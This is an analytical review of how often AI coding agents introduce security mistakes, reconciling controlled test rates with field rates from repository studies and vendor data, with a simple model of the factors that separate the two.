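A model can leave a flaw in four out of ten test tasks while the code that agents commit has one finding in thousands of lines. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a rate per line of code. The table lists the best controlled figure for each mistake beside the best field figure.

| Mistake | Controlled studies | Field studies | Can they be compared? |
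|---|---|---|---|
| Committed secrets | No rate for ordinary tasks | Kraishan: credential pattern in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's | No |
| Invented packages | Churilov: 2.2–3.4% of answers | No rate | No |
| Packages with a known vulnerability | Wang, Wu and colleagues: 37–56% of tasks | Singla and colleagues: 2.46% of packages agents added or updated, 1.64% for people | Partly: same mistake, different units |
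| Weakened access control | No rate for ordinary tasks | Deng and colleagues: 64% of 200 vibe-coded apps | No |
| Vulnerable code | Veracode: 38% of tasks in October 2026 | Baumann and colleagues: 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines for vibe coding, 0.12 for human-only work | Only with further assumptions |

The comparison is closest to fair for vulnerable packages, because both studies checked version numbers against public vulnerability lists. The controlled rate is 15 to 23 times the field rate, but Wang, Wu and colleagues chose libraries with recorded vulnerabilities and made the models name a version, so the ratio doesn't show how much the test exaggerates.

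People often quote vulnerability rates from controlled and deployed studies together. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a 45% failure rate for generated samples and then the 12.1% of AI-credited files in which Schreiber and Tippe found a weakness. The 45% refers to short functions that each target one flaw, while the 12.1% refers to whole files with any warning that has a CWE number. Neither study measured how many flaws developers remove before committing the code, so the difference doesn't show that they remove about three-quarters of them.

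### A model that connects the two kinds of rate

A simple formula shows what lies between a test result and a field result:

findings per commit = security-relevant choices per commit × failure rate per choice × share of flaws surviving review × detector recall + false alarms per commit

Controlled studies measure the failure rate per security-relevant choice, while field studies measure the security findings in the finished code. A security-relevant choice is a point where the code's author can do something safely or unsafely, such as building a database query from a visitor's text.

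SWE-chat's rate of 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines works out to 0.094 findings per 200-line commit, or about one in every 11 such commits. If the failure rate per choice is 44%, the rate at which models left a flaw in Veracode's July 2026 test, and the detector raises no false alarms, then the other three factors must multiply to 0.094 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.21, which many combinations of values would satisfy.

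| Choices per commit | Flaws surviving review | Detector recall | Product of the three | Real flaws per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 90% | 0.21 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 53% | 0.21 | 18 |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 0.21 | 44 |

Each row gives the same field rate, but the committed code in the last row contains about four times as many real flaws as the code in the first. The example shows how the two published figures can both be correct, but it is not an estimate, because nobody has measured how many security-relevant choices an ordinary commit contains or how many flaws survive review.

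The assumptions about commit size and false alarms also matter. The median Claude Code commit in Horikawa and colleagues' data changed 60 lines, and using that size would give 0.028 findings per commit instead of 0.094. If half of the findings were false alarms, the product of the three factors would only have to be 0.11. False alarms are a realistic concern for SWE-chat, where a third of the findings involve version tags in automated jobs.

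The formula also multiplies averages, which works only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half of all commits contain 0.1 choices each and reviewers catch half of their flaws, while the other half contain 0.9 choices each and get no review. The averages, 0.5 choices and 75% survival, multiply to 0.375. The correct average is 0.475, about a quarter higher, because the riskier commits get less review.

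### Why tests may overstate field rates

Researchers pick test tasks that involve a security-relevant choice, but much everyday work involves none. In Baumann and colleagues' September data, users asked the agent to create new code in only 12.1% of prompts. They asked it to explain existing code or behaviour in 18.2%, and 12.6% involved Git operations such as commits and merges. A test made up entirely of writing database queries and web pages will produce far more flaws per task than this mix would.

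The subject of the work also affects the rates measured in field data. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which people accepted or rejected without discussion. In 98.53% of them, the number of vulnerabilities in the project did not change. Rabbi and colleagues scanned security-related agent pull requests and found that 15.4% added at least one finding. Part of this gap comes from how changes were counted, since a silent pull request that adds one flaw and removes another counts as no change. Still, a study that selects pull requests about security will probably find more flaws than one that doesn't.

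Most tests also leave out the user, who may reject bad code. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code agents produced reached a commit. People deleted another 29.8%, and agents rewrote most of the rest. The deletions lower the number of flaws per committed line only if people delete flawed code more often than sound code.

There is little evidence that people filter AI-written code for security. In *The Quiet Contributions*, a pull request's effect on vulnerabilities did not influence whether people accepted it, and Rabbi and colleagues found a similar result for security-related changes. The best evidence for filtering is the trial in which students wrote a C program. Their finished code was not meaningfully worse with an assistant, even though raw suggestions can contain vulnerabilities, according to *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), a post about the trial. But people make so many errors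 in C anyway, according to the same post, that a difference between the groups could be hard to see.

A model without tools can't look up facts that an agent could check. This matters most for packages. In Sharma and colleagues' test, install commands kept both agents' Python and JavaScript packages up to date. Tools help less with vulnerable code. The agent in Zhao and colleagues' study had tools, but most of its working solutions were insecure. Ordinary tests check whether a feature works, so insecure code often passes them.

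### Why tests may understate them

Many tests ask for a single function or start with an empty folder, whereas most real projects contain years of older code. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy security flaws from such code. In their web experiment, other backends influenced agents more as the number of those backends rose from one to five, at least when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. A mature project may contain dozens of examples, and each flaw an agent copies becomes another example for the next agent.

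Secure neighbouring code lowered the rate of security mistakes in the experiment, so an agent may make fewer of them in a well-kept project than in an empty folder. Whether existing code raises or lowers the average field rate depends on how secure typical projects are, which the experiment didn't measure.

Real sessions can also run much longer than tests. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied traces of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and contained three user requests, but the longest tenth lasted about three hours or more. In 7.8% of sessions, the software shortened the conversation to make room for new text. This step, called context compaction, removed over 70% of the prompt and could delete an early instruction such as "never commit the .env file". Liu and colleagues didn't measure security,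 so their study doesn't show how often this happens. But a long session also gives the agent more time to find and fix its own mistakes.

Non-expert users may not know what to ask for. When Deng and colleagues reran past failures, asking for code that was "ready for production" more than halved the rate at which flaws returned. A test whose prompts mention security therefore underestimates the rate for users who never think about it. But a detailed technical request made flaws return more often, so technical knowledge does not guarantee a safer prompt.

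Professional experience may not help much either. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional software engineers using AI assistants for security-relevant tasks and found that their experience did not reliably predict how secure their work was. The sample is small and contains no beginners, so it is weak evidence about people who publish an app without being able to read its code.

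Finally, most tests end when the code is written, but some of the worst mistakes happen during deployment. The Lovable exposures came from missing or faulty database rules, which a test of the app's code alone could miss. Soualhi and Suleiman found that reviewers check agents' deployment changes less often than people's, so they have fewer chances to catch such mistakes. Tests of isolated code probably, on balance, understate the rate of access-control mistakes in real use.

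### Why field comparisons don't show what AI caused

SWE-chat's vibe-coded commits had a higher rate of findings, but the people, projects and tasks also differed. A difference in projects alone can produce such a gap, so the higher rate doesn't show that the same developers would have made fewer mistakes by writing the code themselves.

Suppose web applications have 0.5 findings per 1,000 lines and software libraries have 0.1, whoever writes them. If agents write 80% of their lines in web applications and people write only 20% of theirs there, the agents' overall rate is

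0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

and the people's rate is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The agents appear 2.3 times as likely to leave a flaw, although they do exactly as well as people on each kind of project.

Projects differ widely in practice. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than in how they handled people's. The study measured delay and rejection rather than security, but a project's code, rules and reviewers could similarly affect security flaws.

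Kraishan found that agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of code quality and maintenance. An average for "AI code" therefore depends partly on which agents wrote most of the sample, and it will change as users switch tools.

Matching each piece of AI code with similar human code removes some of these differences. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) did this for code that was probably AI-written and found security differences that depended on the programming language. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on which language dominates its sample. In the 2026 paper, AI-involved commits were smaller than human ones, whereas Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people in the same projects. The two studies may disagree because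 different methods of finding AI commits find different kinds of work.

### Studies of the same projects before and after adoption

Researchers can better estimate the effect of an AI tool by tracking projects before and after they adopt it and comparing them with similar projects that don't, a design called difference-in-differences. If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the similar projects, researchers would attribute 30 of the 50 extra warnings to adoption. They have to assume that, without adoption, both groups would have changed in the same way.

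He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this design to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 repositories that contained Cursor's configuration files and treated the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. They matched these by programming language, age and past activity with 1,380 repositories that never adopted Cursor. After adoption, warnings from the static analyser SonarQube rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months.

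*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to several coding agents, dating adoption from a project's first agent pull request. Warnings rose by 18% in 401 repositories that showed no sign of AI editors. They rose by 19% in 117 repositories that had used one before, but that group was too small for statistical significance. In the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues describe such early differences as a concern.

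Both studies adjusted for the number of lines in each project, so the extra warnings should not simply reflect larger projects. But both count security warnings together with reliability and maintainability warnings, so neither reports a separate result for security. If a project had 100 warnings, five of them about security, and the total rose to 130 after adoption, the number of security warnings could have tripled, stayed at five or fallen to zero. SonarQube sorts its warnings by type, so the researchers could probably separate the security warnings without collecting new data.

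The averages also combine teams with different results. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis of coding agents and split the projects by whether they had committed instructions or settings for AI tools. Among projects new to AI tools, warnings rose 1.7 times as much in those without such files as in those with them. The files may help agents follow a project's standards, but teams that write them may also be more careful in general, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

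The "before" period in these studies included some AI use. Developers in either group may have used chatbots or autocompletion that left no trace, so the estimates measure the effect of adopting a particular tool compared with whatever they were already using.

Apiiro's vendor study *More Code = Wider Attack Surface* examined thousands of repositories at one Fortune 500 customer over two and a half years. It found that the company's attack surface, the places where an attacker could try to get in, expanded as its developers adopted GitHub Copilot. This is a correlation within one company, which may have been growing for other reasons. A larger attack surface also doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since every new feature adds to it.

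### Studies of the same developers

Comparing each developer's AI-assisted work with their own unassisted work removes fixed differences between people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that one company's pull-request output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. After adjusting for differences between developers and for company-wide changes in each month, the study attributes a smaller increase, to 1.46 times the earlier level, to AI. It measured output rather than security, but a simple before-and-after comparison of flaws could mislead in the same way.

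*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared sessions with and without AI assistance by the same 22 developers during the same period. The design is strong, but only seven developers had at least 50 commits of each kind. The study measured code churn, which is how much code people later change, and reports no security result.

Unlike these field studies, the controlled study *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a security result. In it, 44 professionals worked on security tasks with and without Copilot, and none produced fully secure work either way. The human baseline can therefore be poor, though people may behave differently on a set exercise than in their own projects.

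Comparisons of later repairs within the same projects favour agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted, or undid, Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Across three agents, human bug fixes also followed agents' changes to the same file less often than chance would predict. This is evidence against agents introducing more defects of every kind, but it is weaker evidence about security, because a missing permission check can go years without causing a visible bug. Agents may also get tasks that are less likely to need repair.

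### What vendors' usage data could settle

The companies that run coding agents are in the best position to measure these rates. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, analysed a one-week sample of 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million Copilot users. A mistake that occurred once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 1,350 times in a sample of that size, but about twice in SWE-chat's nearly 18,000 sessions.

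The study measured computing load, so it can't provide a security rate. It recorded the time and length of each model call, the names of the tools the agent used and whether each tool call succeeded. It did not collect prompts, source code, model outputs or command details, to protect users' privacy. Tool calls failed in 9% of turns, and some of those failures may have been attempts to install packages that don't exist, but nobody can tell how many without seeing the commands.

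A vendor would need five kinds of records to fill in the formula for field rates.

| Record | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Tasks, with the type of project | How often ordinary work involves a security-relevant choice |
| Agents' suggestions | The failure rate per choice |
| What users accept, edit or delete | The share of flaws that survive |
| Final code, with a sample checked by hand | Detector recall and false alarms |
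| Later fixes and security incidents | Which flaws mattered, and how long they lasted |

Code that the same users typed themselves would provide a baseline. Vendors could limit the privacy risk by scanning code on the user's machine and collecting only counts of mistakes, although someone would still have to check a sample with the owners' permission. Even vendors have incomplete data, because users may finish the code in another editor or deploy it through another company's service.

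Vendors could also run experiments that outside researchers can't. If a company gave a new security instruction to a random half of its users, the two groups would have similar people, projects and tasks on average, so a later difference in flaws would be good evidence that the instruction caused it. The experiment would show whether an improvement seen in tests carries over to real work, though it would compare two versions of an agent rather than agents with human programmers.

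No vendor appears to have published a rate of security mistakes by its own agent in ordinary use. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. Over 30 days, the company's security scanner examined more than 1.2 million commits in outside testers' repositories and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about 0.07 and 0.9 per 100 commits. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the commits were AI-written, so these rates can't be attributed to either agents or people. The scanner is also designed to report only high-confidence findings, and OpenAI presents the low rate as a sign that it produces few false alarms.

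Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reports that v0, the company's app builder, has blocked more than 100,000 insecure deployments since its launch. This suggests that many mistakes reach the last step before release. But Vercel, which promotes the blocking as a reason to choose v0, doesn't give the total number of deployments, so the share blocked is unknown. It would be about 10% if there were 1 million deployments and about 0.1% if there were 100 million.
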